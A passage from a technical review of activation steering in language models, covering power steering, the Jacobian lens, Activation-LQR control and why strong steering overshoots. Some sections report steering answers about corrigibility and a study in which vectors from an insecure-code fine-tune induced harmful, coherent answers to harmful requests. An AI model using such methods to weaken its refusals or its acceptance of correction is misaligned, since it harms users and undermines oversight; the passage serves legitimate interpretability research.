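where $F$ stands for the layers in between. Repeating the search at right angles to the vectors already found gives more vectors. Since nobody specifies a behaviour in advance, someone has to read the steered text to find out what each vector does. In one small base model (a model trained only to continue text), a MELBO vector replaced guessed answers with step-by-step reasoning.

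Power steering (2026) solves the same problem for very small vectors. The change at the later layer is then $J\theta$, so the best direction is the one that $J$ stretches most. Calculating all of $J$ would be expensive, but a method called power iteration finds this direction without doing so. It starts with a random vector $v$ and repeats

$$v \leftarrow \frac{J^\top J v}{\|J^\top J v\|}$$

In each round, $J$ carries $v$ up to the later layer and its transpose $J^\top$ carries the result back down. This multiplies the part of $v$ along each singular direction by the square of that direction's gain, so the most stretched direction soon dominates. The two-coordinate block from earlier, which adds twice the second coordinate to the first, has gains of 2.41 and 0.41, so each round increases the part along the more stretched direction by a factor of 34 relative to the other. Starting from $(1,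 0)$, one round gives $(0.45, 0.89)$, and three rounds give $(0.383, 0.924)$, which matches the most stretched direction to three decimal places.

In a language model, each round has four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the activations at the later layer.
2. Calculate $Jv$. Backpropagation only multiplies by $J^\top$, but $J^\top u$ is linear in $u$, so differentiating it with respect to $u$ gives access to $J$ as well. This takes two backward passes.
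3. Backpropagate $Jv$ to the earlier layer, which gives $J^\top J v$.
4. Rescale the result to length 1.

Five rounds were enough in every model tested, which gives the usual figure of about 15 passes per pair of layers. That figure includes only the backward passes, not the five forward runs, and applies only if each pass handles all 12 directions as a batch. Mapping every pair of layers in Qwen3-8B for one prompt takes about 30 minutes on eight A100 GPUs.

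### Large gains with small effects

For each pair of layers, the sensitivity map contains 12 singular values and the KL divergence that each of the 12 vectors causes. In Qwen3-8B, vectors added between the lower middle and the upper middle of the network gave the most consistently large divergences, while vectors from the last third had less effect. Even when strengths were scaled to the norm of the residual stream, some vectors from very early layers had a large effect only because they made the text incoherent.

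The leading vector depended mostly on the layer where it was added. With injection at layer 14, the leading vectors for target layers 19 and 27 had a cosine similarity of 0.96. Leading vectors for different injection layers had little in common.

Sometimes a lower-ranked vector produced a larger KL divergence in the output than the vector with the largest singular value from the same pair of layers. One reason is that power steering measures the change in the later layer's multilayer perceptron, and much of that change may not affect the logits.

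The length of a change can be a misleading measure of its effect. In Gemma 4 31B, the learned scaling factors in the final normalisation shrink some coordinates about 30 times more than others. Without these factors, a few directions seem to dominate the Jacobian, but steering along them has very little effect. Measuring the change in the logits instead only partly solves the problem, because the strongest directions in the early layers then mostly raise the logits of a huge number of very unlikely tokens, whose probabilities stay close to zero.

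Some vectors with a large KL divergence only changed the formatting, or produced one nonsensical token and then almost the same text as before, so a large divergence did not guarantee a change in behaviour. The map may also miss useful vectors because it includes only one sign of each. $J$ stretches $v$ and $-v$ equally, but many vectors steer in only one of the two directions.

### Arithmetic in a base model

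The clearest success was in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The prompts gave examples that showed only the final answer, then asked a question such as "a=5+6, b=2+7, what is a*b?" Without steering, the model copied this pattern and guessed, getting about 6% right. A search over all 378 pairs of layers found a vector at layer 7, calculated for target layer 25, that raised accuracy to 90%. With this vector, the model wrote out both sums and then multiplied them. The vector ranked second for that pair of layers, and the top-ranked one didn't help.

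With 12 vectors per pair, there were more than 4,500 candidates, so the best score was probably partly luck. Further tests of the same vector give a better idea of how well it works:

| Task | Unsteered accuracy (%) | Steered accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of problem | 7.5 | 80.0 |
| Two-digit addition | 0.0 | 71.2 |
| Three variables | 6.2 | 85.0 |
| Chained operations | 11.2 | 83.8 |
| Easy word problems | 96.0 | 94.4 |
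| Hard word problems | 79.0 | 68.0 |

The unsteered model could already multiply two numbers with 97.5% accuracy, so the vector seems to have brought out an existing skill that the format of the prompt suppressed. This is expected, because the leading singular vectors are directions that the network already amplifies. The effect was somewhat fragile. These tests sampled tokens at random, and when the model always produced the most likely token instead, it sometimes went back to guessing.

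### Comparison with MELBO and a difference of means

Another experiment steered Qwen3-14B on 120 multiple-choice questions about corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown. MELBO and power steering each used a single prompt to produce 12 vectors at layer 7, with layer 32 as the target. The difference-of-means vector was computed from 150 prompts and applied at layer 22.

Power steering and MELBO worked about equally well, and both shifted the answers more than the difference of means did. All the methods left many questions on the wrong side. At high strengths, MELBO and power steering also often kept the model from giving a clear answer, which never happened with the difference of means. Combining the Jacobians of 32 prompts did not improve power steering.

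The comparison with the difference of means isn't quite fair. MELBO and power steering each had 12 candidate vectors, and the choice among them depended on how they affected the evaluation questions. The difference of means had only one candidate. The same range of strengths may also have been smaller relative to the residual stream at layer 22, where the stream's norm is usually larger.

The similar results for MELBO and power steering are more informative, because both methods used the same layers and number of candidates. MELBO optimises the vector at its full length, while power steering uses only the response to a tiny change. In this case, the Jacobian at the original activation was good enough to find a useful direction, but it could not predict the strength at which the answers would become unclear.

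### Solving for a particular word

Power steering finds a direction first and leaves its meaning to be discovered later. The Jacobian lens starts from a word. Researchers at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). For each layer $\ell$, they averaged the Jacobian from that layer to the last layer $L$ over 1,000 prompts:

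$$\bar J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The average covers every token $t$ where a change could start and every token $t'$ from there onwards where it could arrive, so it includes what attention passes on. To read an activation, one multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the output layer:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(\bar J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

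Replacing $\bar J_\ell$ with the identity matrix, which leaves every direction unchanged, gives the logit lens. The two lenses mostly agree in the last several layers.

The same matrix also produces steering vectors. If $u_w$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for the word $w$, then

$$v_w = \bar J_\ell^\top u_w$$

is the direction that raises the word's score fastest, on average over the prompts. The two-coordinate block shows how this differs from both the most stretched direction and the output layer's own direction. As before, the output layer computes the Paris logit minus the London logit as twice the second coordinate minus the first, so $u = (-1, 2)$ and $J^\top u = (-1, 0)$. Each vector in the table has length 1 when added:

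| Added vector | Length on arrival | Change in Paris minus London |
|---|---|---|
| Most stretched, $(0.38, 0.92)$ | 2.41 | −0.38 |
| Output layer's direction, $(-0.45, 0.89)$ | 1.61 | 0.45 |
| Calculated from the Jacobian, $(-1, 0)$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The vector calculated from the Jacobian is the shortest on arrival but does the most for Paris. The most stretched vector slightly favours London.

Many other vectors have the same effect on Paris, because adding any multiple of $(0, 1)$ to $(-1, 0)$ contributes zero to the difference. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a general version for all logits. If the Jacobian sends a vector to zero, adding that vector to a steering vector leaves the logits unchanged, to a first approximation, so a steering vector cannot be uniquely identified from its effect on the output. This may help explain how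 Cai and colleagues found eight sets of steering vectors at right angles to one another that all worked.

### What averaging keeps

As described earlier, averaging can hide a vector that has different effects on different prompts. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* splits the averaged Jacobian's response to a direction $v$ into three factors:

$$\|\bar J v\| = \rho_c\,\rho_\tau\,a$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the response, $\rho_\tau$ measures how well responses agree across later tokens, and $\rho_c$ measures how well they agree across contexts. Both measures range from 0 to 1. If a vector typically produces a response of length 3, but the agreement is only 0.5 across tokens and 0.2 across contexts, the averaged response has length 0.3.

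The paper tested the theory on small transformers trained on artificial data. Varying one factor at a time reordered the lens's leading directions mostly as the theory predicted.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains why the average Jacobian, which is an average of local slopes, might be usable for reading an activation. If activations followed a multivariate normal distribution, the average Jacobian would be the best linear map for predicting the final activation from the earlier one. Real activations are far from normally distributed, however. A map that predicts well for naturally occurring activations may also predict badly once steering has moved the activation to an unusual value.

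### Noise, concepts and next tokens

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens's top words are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. From about 38% to 92% of the way up, they often name abstract concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the next word. In the last few layers, they become predictions of the next token. Similarly, when Claude Opus 4.5 was given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens's top result was 21 at first, then 42 in higher layers, and 49 only in the final layers.

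The noise in the early layers could mean that they contain no such concepts, or that the averaged Jacobian fails to detect them. In an experiment that didn't depend on the lens, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and gradually changed the proportions. In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed near one country and then switched sharply to the other.

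This looks much like the edge of an activation plateau. No single matrix can describe such a switch, which may partly explain why the lens is noisy in the layers below it.

### Swapping and adding concepts

Gurnee and colleagues mostly intervened by exchanging one concept for another. For the lens vectors $v_s$ and $v_t$ of two words, let $V$ be the matrix with these vectors as its columns. They calculated the activation's two coordinates $c = V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, and swapped them:

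$$h \leftarrow h + V\big(\text{swap}(c) - c\big)$$

This leaves everything at right angles to the two vectors unchanged. When the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, like this one, the swap made the new answer the most likely in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

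A broader test used 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when Gurnee and colleagues doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. It failed mostly when the original activation barely pointed along the lens vector of the word to be replaced. One can calculate this overlap without any steering, so it might help predict which concepts are worth trying to swap.

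The lens also helps identify which part of an ordinary concept vector matters. Gurnee and colleagues took the average activation for a concept, subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and split the result into a combination of 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, or about a quarter of its length. Yet when both parts had the same length, swapping the lens part brought the intended word into the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Swapping pure lens vectors succeeded in 88%. Most of the length of the concept vector, which is essentially a difference of means, therefore had little effect in this task.

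These swaps act on many tokens and, in most experiments, on a range of layers, so they are a stronger intervention than adding one vector at one layer. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested plain addition in Qwen3-VL-2B, a model trained on images and text. They subtracted the lens vector for the object in a photo from the vector for a different object, scaled the result to 8% of the image tokens' typical length, and added it to those tokens. The model named the new object in 99% of tests. When a picture had a dog in each half and they added the vector to only one half, the answer changed only for that half.

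The Jacobian of the layers before the injection can also produce a steering vector. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) calculates such a matrix for the phrase "The Golden Gate", multiplies the embeddings of a new prompt by it, and adds the scaled result at an intermediate layer. This made a model continue "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. The matrix contains no information about how the later layers will respond to the vector.

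### Reading without steering

An attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens in GPT-2 failed. The logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. In the early layers of the small model, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the token thousands of places down, while the logit lens never ranked it much below 40th. The Jacobian lens was also worse for tokens up to five positions ahead, where averaging over later tokens should have helped.

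More data didn't help, although the averages still covered at most 150 texts instead of 1,000. Skipping a different number of tokens at the start of each text improved the early ranks up to twentyfold, but the logit lens still did better everywhere. GPT-2 may be a hard test because the logit lens works unusually well there. The experiment also tested the lens vectors only for reading, so they might still work for steering GPT-2.

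*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (October 2026) connected an image encoder to language models trained only on text, and found that reading and steering gave different results. In GLM-5.2, which has 743 billion parameters, it added the lens vector for "cat" to the image tokens of dog pictures, at 20% of the stream's length. "Cat" overtook "dog" in 22 to 24 of 24 tests (12 images at two layers each). A random vector, the unembedding row for "cat" and a difference of means each succeeded at most once at the same strength. Adding the lens vector to the text of the question never worked. This experiment compares the lens vector with a difference of means much more directly than the corrigibility experiment does, but it used very few images.

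The same procedure failed in Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. It changed the answer in at most 1 of 12 tests at any dose, even though the models named the animals correctly without steering. The paper notes that the image can be read from the same directions in these models, while no dose changes the output. However, the lens also read the images poorly in these models, so this is weak evidence that a direction can work well for reading and still fail to steer. Model size may not be the cause, since the Qwen3 models also differed from GLM-5.2 in their training. Murphy and Brostow successfully steered a Qwen3 model with only 2 billion parameters, although they added their vectors inside the vision encoder.

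A language experiment by Gurnee and colleagues is more convincing. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, and the name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often regardless of the task. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer when the model had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. But when it had to continue the passage, the model kept writing fluent Spanish. The lens identified the concept correctly, but the model didn't rely on that representation to choose which language to write in.

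### Planning corrections at every layer

The methods described so far choose a vector in advance and make no further corrections in later layers. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) instead plan a correction at every layer and adjust its size to the activation at that layer. Their method, Activation-LQR, uses the linear quadratic regulator, a standard tool for keeping a machine or aircraft close to a planned path.

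The method starts with a difference of means at each layer $k$, with length $\mu_k$ and direction $\hat v_k$. The target is an activation whose component along $\hat v_k$ is $\lambda\mu_k$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. The method then calculates the Jacobian $J_k$ of each block once, at the average activation for the desired behaviour. The regulator finds the corrections that minimise a weighted sum, over all layers, of the squared distance from the target and the squared size of the corrections.

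A one-dimensional example shows how the correction depends on the Jacobian. Suppose the activation is 10 units from its target, and the next block multiplies this error by $g$. If the regulator weights squared errors and squared corrections equally and no other layers follow, the best correction after the block is $5g$. The regulator therefore removes 6 units if the block amplifies the error to 12, but only 2.5 if the block halves it to 5.

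With more layers, the regulator works from the top down. It uses a matrix $S_k$ for how much an error at layer $k$ will eventually cost, after all the later blocks and corrections have acted on it:

$$K_k = (S_{k+1} + R_k)^{-1} S_{k+1} J_k$$

Here $R_k$ is the cost of making a correction. While the model writes, Skifstad and colleagues measure how far the latest token's activation $h_k$ falls short of the target, and after the next block they add

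$$\big(\lambda\mu_k - \hat v_k^\top h_k\big)\,K_k \hat v_k$$

The bracketed term is how far the activation falls short of its target, so the correction shrinks to zero as it gets there. The vector $K_k \hat v_k$ is fixed, so the method amounts to adding a steering vector at each layer, with a strength that depends on the activation. The context-dependent vectors of Cai and colleagues work in much the same way but must be trained.

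If $S_{k+1}$ and $R_k$ are both the identity, the correction is half of what the missing part of the activation would have become after passing through the block. So the method accounts for how the block turns and stretches the direction, instead of adding the same difference of means again.

### Are Jacobians similar enough to reuse?

Calculating new Jacobians for every prompt would be slow, so Skifstad and colleagues reuse one set. This works only if a block responds similarly to the same change on different prompts. To check, they calculated 50 Jacobians per layer in Gemma-2-2B and compared the directions of each block's largest responses, weighted by their gains. A score of 1 means the directions match exactly.

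For unrelated prompts, the similarity reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers but was lower in between. For prompts about the same concept, it was about 0.5 in the middle layers. The Jacobians therefore differ most between prompts in the middle layers, where people most often steer.

The score also leaves out the directions that a block responds to. Consider two Jacobians:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

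Both matrices produce output only along the first coordinate, so their similarity is 1. But the matrix on the left passes on $(1, 0)$ and removes $(0, 1)$, while the matrix on the right removes $(1, 0)$ and turns $(0, 1)$ into $(1, 0)$. The skip connection makes such an extreme case unlikely in a real block, but a score of 0.8 still doesn't guarantee a similar response to a particular steering vector. Small differences between blocks also multiply over many layers. This may be why *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* found large differences between average and individual Jacobians across half a network.

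Skifstad and colleagues derived a bound on how far these errors can take the activation from its planned path. If $e_k$ is the deviation at layer $k$, then

$$\|e_k\| \le \|\Phi_{k,1}\|\,\|e_1\| + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \|\Phi_{k,i+1}\| \left(\|\varepsilon_i\| + \frac{L_i}{2}\|e_i\|^2\right)$$

$\Phi_{k,i}$ is the product of the matrices $J - K$ from layer $i$ up to layer $k$, and it describes how the corrected network passes on an error. The term $\varepsilon_i$ accounts for the difference between a single run and the planned path, which consists of average activations that no single run follows exactly. $L_i$ measures how strongly the block curves away from the linear approximation given by its Jacobian. If the corrected network multiplies errors by at most 0.8 per layer, an error from ten layers below contributes at most 11% of its original size. With a factor of 1.1, the upper bound is 2.6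 times the original size.

In 10 test runs on Gemma-2-2B, the deviation stayed below the bound at every layer. However, Skifstad and colleagues estimated $L_i$ from the largest curvature they observed in sample runs, so the bound might not hold for a new prompt with larger curvature. Even if the activations stay close to the planned ones, the model might not produce the desired text.

### Toxicity and truthfulness

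To test the method, Skifstad and colleagues measured how often models continued 1,000 prompts with toxic text, repeating the test five times. They also measured truthfulness on questions designed to invite common misconceptions. The truthfulness score is the percentage of truthful answers times the percentage of informative ones, so a model can't score well with truthful but uninformative answers.

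The closest comparison is S-PID, a simpler feedback controller that uses the same targets but no Jacobians. The table also gives the best result among the other steering methods tested on each model:

| | Unsteered | S-PID | Best other method | Activation-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Toxic continuations (%)** | | | | |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
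| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72 | 0.28 | 1.62 | 0.22 |
| **Truthfulness score** | | | | |
| Gemma-2-2B | 48.6 | 58.3 | 63.5 | 67.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.2 | 63.0 | 62.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 53.2 | 61.5 | 71.6 | 76.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 55.3 | 78.5 | 55.9 | 84.7 |

Activation-LQR has the best result in every row, but some of its leads are too small to be meaningful. In Qwen-2.5-14B, toxicity rates of 0.12% and 0.16% correspond to 6 and 8 toxic texts out of 5,000. Its lead over S-PID on truthfulness in Llama is also within the margin of error. Toxicity fell by a factor of 17 to 43 in these four models, less than the 30 to over 50 reported in the paper's summary of its results.

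Part of Activation-LQR's advantage may come from steering more strongly. In the truthfulness test, it lowered Qwen-2.5-14B's score on a general knowledge exam from 78.8% to 71.7%, while S-PID lowered it to 75.9%. It would be fairer to compare the two methods at the same drop in exam score.

S-PID differs from Activation-LQR in more than the Jacobians, since it doesn't weigh the cost of corrections across all layers. Running Activation-LQR with every $J_k$ replaced by the identity matrix would isolate the Jacobians' contribution. The controller would still plan ahead and respond to the current activation, but it would assume that each block passes the steering direction on unchanged.

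## Why does stronger steering overshoot?

Doubling the strength of a steering vector that works can turn a fluent answer into repeated fragments. The Jacobian at zero strength can't predict this, because networks stop responding in proportion to the strength. Steering at many layers or tokens can also apply a much larger total dose than people intend.

### When the vector takes over the stream

Because each block normalises its input, a long enough vector crowds out the original activation. Suppose someone adds a vector at right angles to it. The table compares the turn that the Jacobian predicts with the actual turn, and gives the size of the original activation's part in the block's input, where 1 is its size without steering:

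| Length of the vector relative to the activation | Predicted turn | Actual turn | Original part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 5.7° | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 29° | 27° | 0.89 |
| 1 | 57° | 45° | 0.71 |
| 3 | 172° | 72° | 0.32 |
| 10 | 573° | 84° | 0.10 |

A strong vector therefore has less and less additional effect on the block's input, while what the prompt put there fades away.

Attention weights saturate too, because they come from a softmax. If a head divides its attention equally between two tokens and steering raises the score of one of them by 1, that token's weight goes from 0.50 to 0.73. Raising the score by 5 instead of 4 adds only 0.01 to the weight. If the same vector is added at every token, very high strengths make all the tokens' normalised activations nearly identical, so there are almost no differences between tokens for attention to detect or pass on.

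*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* proves where this ends. Normalisation limits how much the blocks can write in response to the vector, but the vector itself can grow without limit. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the logits approach

$$z \to W_U\,\text{norm}(v)$$

and no longer depend on the prompt. This limit is the logit lens reading of the steering vector. Even a vector that works through indirect paths at moderate strength ends up acting only through the direct path. Nadaf's function vectors, which mostly decode to unrelated word fragments, should therefore produce such fragments if someone pushes them far enough. The paper's experiments fit this: at a strength of 200, the most likely tokens usually matched the concept for vectors from middle and late layers ("murderous" for evil, for example), but less often for early ones.

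### Token probabilities between zero and infinity

For intermediate strengths, the paper uses a simplified model with these assumptions:

- A concept is a set of tokens, and no token belongs to two concepts.
- Each context contains tokens from only one concept, and every token is more likely after contexts from its own concept.
- The model has no layers. It stores one vector per context, multiplies it by an output matrix, and has learned the training probabilities perfectly.

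Let $M(z)$ be the average log-probability of token $z$ after the contexts that show the target concept, minus its average after the contrasting ones. Adding a difference of means with strength $\alpha$ then raises each logit by $\alpha M(z)$, which gives

$$p_\alpha(z \mid c) = \frac{p(z \mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z' \mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

For example, suppose the target concept is joy and has two tokens. "Happy" starts with a probability of 0.04 and has $M = 2$, "ecstatic" starts at 0.001 with $M = 3$, and all other tokens have $M = 0$:

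| Strength | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.003 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.00001 |

The concept's total probability rises along an S-shaped curve. "Happy" rises to 0.68 near a strength of 2.5 and then loses out to "ecstatic". The derivative explains why:

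$$\frac{d\,p_\alpha(z)}{d\alpha} = p_\alpha(z)\,\big(M(z) - \mathbb{E}_\alpha[M]\big)$$

A token gains probability only while its $M$ is above the current average. That average rises with steering strength, so tokens start to lose probability one after another until only the token with the highest $M$ is left. By then the concept is fully present, but the model can output only that token.

The paper measures distortion by the rise in cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the actual next token. For small strengths it is

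$$\Delta \text{CE}(\alpha) \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\;\mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}_c(M)\big]$$

where the variance is over next tokens in context $c$, and $\mathbb{E}_c$ averages over contexts. In the example, doubling the strength from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly doubles the gain in the concept's probability, from 0.009 to 0.019, but quadruples the rise in cross-entropy, from 0.0009 to 0.0037. Weak steering is therefore cheap, and each further step costs more. The approximation soon fails, however. At a strength of 4 it gives a rise of 1.3, while the exact rise is 5.3.

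The paper concludes that steering always harms overall performance. In the simplified model, this follows from assuming perfect training, because a model already at the minimum cross-entropy can only get worse. A real model isn't exactly at the minimum, so a small push in the right direction could help slightly. In tests on eleven models, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text rose for both positive and negative steering, then levelled off at high strengths, as it should when the prompt no longer matters.

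The S-shaped curve appeared in most tests of concept presence, but less reliably for early layers and for Llama 2. The model that judged the texts counted a concept as present if it found any related word, even when the text was nonsense. These curves therefore can't show the strength at which the text became useless.

### A measured dose curve

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, did measure this. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code, which also makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. At each layer, they subtracted the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's and used the difference as a steering vector. They then steered the original model at layers 0 to 15 and gave it 313 harmful requests. Another model scored the coherence of each answer from 0 to 100, and answers above 50 counted as coherent:

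| Strength | Coherent answers | Mean coherence | Harmful and coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 | 94.05 | 1 |
| 3 | 63 | 26.43 | 40 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.30 | 0 |

The number of answers that were both harmful and coherent rose from 27 at strength 2 to a peak of 117 at strength 2.5, then fell to 40 at strength 3. By then most answers were incoherent, including one that just repeated the same formatting marker. The drop doesn't mean the model became safer, because 40 of the 63 coherent answers were still harmful.

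Raising the steering strength from 2.5 to 3 removed about two thirds of the successes, so the useful range was narrow. Cao and colleagues caution that testing five strengths on one set of vectors doesn't establish a general optimum.

Internal activations can overshoot as well. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, added a vector to a single token at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At this layer and four later ones, Morise measured the distance between the pattern of active sparse autoencoder features and the pattern in texts of the target kind. As the steering strength increased, the distance fell to a minimum and then rose in a roughly parabolic curve. The strength that minimized the distance was similar at all five layers, so it may be possible to estimate it at the injection layer. However, the activation that best matches the target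 texts may not produce the best answer.

### Injecting at many layers

A strength of 3 at sixteen layers can be a far larger dose than a strength of 3 at one. The total depends on the angles between the vectors and on the gain of the blocks between them. For sixteen vectors of length 1, just after the last injection, the combined length is:

| Angles between the vectors | No gain | 5% gain per layer |
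|---|---|---|
| All in the same direction | 16 | 23.7 |
| Cosine of 0.5 for every pair | 11.7 | 17.3 |
| Cosine of 0.1 for every pair | 6.3 | 9.4 |
| All at right angles | 4 | 6.1 |

The last column assumes that the blocks stretch every direction equally and leave the angles unchanged. With aligned vectors and a 5% gain, a strength of 3 produces a change of length 71.

Steering with vectors calculated separately at each layer can also add the same change several times. Suppose each of the sixteen layers in the fine-tuned model adds one unit in the same direction. The difference from the original model is then 1 unit after the first layer, 2 after the second and 16 after the last. Adding each layer's full difference to the original model gives $1 + 2 + \dots + 16 = 136$ units, 8.5 times the change that fine-tuning produced. To avoid this, one would add at each layer only the part of the difference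 that changes from lower layers don't already supply.

Cao and colleagues' results suggest that the overlap was less extreme than this. At strength 1, steering produced one harmful, coherent answer, compared with about 62 for the fine-tuned model itself. The vectors may have been poorly aligned, or much of the fine-tuning's effect may have come from layers above 15. Steering only layers 22 to 25 at strength 3 produced 73 such answers in one comparison and 105 in another, compared with 40 for layers 0 to 15. This fits the idea that sixteen injections were too many at that strength, but the layers also differed.

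### Turning an activation and making it longer

Adding a vector usually changes both the direction and the length of an activation. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separates these effects in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It uses difference-of-means vectors to steer truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity three quarters of the way up each network.

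Let $r$ be the activation's length and $c$ its cosine with the steering direction. To reach a target cosine $\gamma$, one has to add a vector of length

$$\alpha = r\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-c^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}} - c\right)$$

For an activation of length 50 that starts at right angles to the steering direction, this gives:

| Target cosine | Length to add | New length | Original part kept if the length stays at 50 |
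|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 50.3 | 99% |
| 0.3 | 15.7 | 52.4 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 28.9 | 57.7 | 87% |
| 0.7 | 49.0 | 70.0 | 71% |

The concepts were encoded almost entirely in the direction of the activations, not their length. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a classifier had 92.5% accuracy on the raw activations and 92.4% after they were all rescaled to length 1. Using only their length, accuracy was 53.4%, close to chance.

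Holding the length constant did harm at high strengths. When Aparin and Gaintseva turned every token's activation to a cosine of 0.7, making it 20% longer than the original reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the steering effect by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Perplexity is $e$ to the power of the cross-entropy, so lower is better. Since 20% was the largest increase they tried, the best length could be greater.

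They suggest that a longer activation can hold more information besides the concept. This is hard to reconcile with normalisation, which gives the next block the same input whatever the activation's length. The length does affect how far the block's response turns the stream when it is added back. A response of length 10, at right angles to the stream, turns a stream of length 50 by 11.3 degrees but one of length 60 by only 9.5 degrees. Lengthening the activation may therefore help because blocks responding to an unusual input then turn it less.

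But when Aparin and Gaintseva added the same fixed vector at every token, restoring the original lengths afterwards made little difference. This may be because some tokens have extremely long activations, especially the first token in Llama and Qwen models. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 50 turns an activation of length 50 by 45 degrees, but one of length 5,000 by only 0.6 degrees. The two methods with the worst perplexity both turned these long activations as much as any others while keeping their length the same, which removes a large part of what they contained. Repeating the experiment without steering the first token would test this explanation.

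Length also varies between prompts. At the last prompt token in Gemma-2-9B, the standard deviation of the length was about 53% of the mean, compared with 6% to 9% in the Llama and Qwen models. A fixed vector can therefore overshoot on one prompt and barely turn the activation on another, particularly in Gemma.

### How long does the effect last?

A steered token can influence later tokens in two ways. Later tokens can attend to its altered activation in the layers above the injection. The word the model generates also becomes part of its next input, which affects every layer.

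Morise tested both by steering one token and examining the next. When the next input was a word chosen in advance, regardless of the steered model's prediction, almost none of the shift carried over. Morise concludes that steering has to continue throughout generation. However, Morise added the vector at the output of layer 16 and measured the next token's activation at the same point. Earlier tokens can affect that activation only through their activations in lower layers, which the vector had not altered. Attention could carry the change only into higher layers, where Morise did not measure the next token. When the next input was the word the steered model had chosen, the activation at layer 16 also shifted little. This result is more informative, but it covers only one word at a few fixed positions in a text.

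In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only the last token of the prompt, or five tokens starting there, then let the model continue without steering. Across four Qwen and OLMo models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering throughout the response, with less loss of general ability. For example, a model steered at a single token answered a request for drug synthesis instructions with "Sorry" and went on to refuse.

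The effect of steering one word depends on how much that word changes the rest of the answer. Suppose steering raises the probability of a refusing first word from 10% to 90%. If the model completes a refusal 95% of the time after such a word and 5% of the time otherwise, the overall refusal rate rises from 14% to 86%. If those completion rates are instead 52% and 48%, it rises only from 48.4% to 51.6%. Morise's fixed positions may mostly have been like the second case, where the word has little effect on what follows, while the start of an answer often has a large effect.

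The first word is probably only part of the explanation. Zhu and Zhu also steered how models formatted the final answer to a maths problem, and the effect persisted through the reasoning before it. The model may have kept attending to the steered tokens, or the reasoning itself may have carried the effect. Their experiments don't distinguish between these two possibilities.

They also derived how much stronger a single injection must be to replace many. If steering adds a vector with strength $\lambda$ at a set of tokens $S$, and a later token gives them attention weights $a_i$, the equivalent strength at token $j$ alone is approximately

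$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

For 128 tokens at a strength of 0.1, this is 12.8 if all the tokens receive equal attention. If token $j$ receives ten times as much attention as each of the others, it is 1.4. In OLMo 3 7B, the predicted strength came closest of those tested to reproducing the attention output of full steering. It may not be the best strength for controlling behaviour, because a perfect match would also reproduce the damage from full steering.

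### When the model returns to the question

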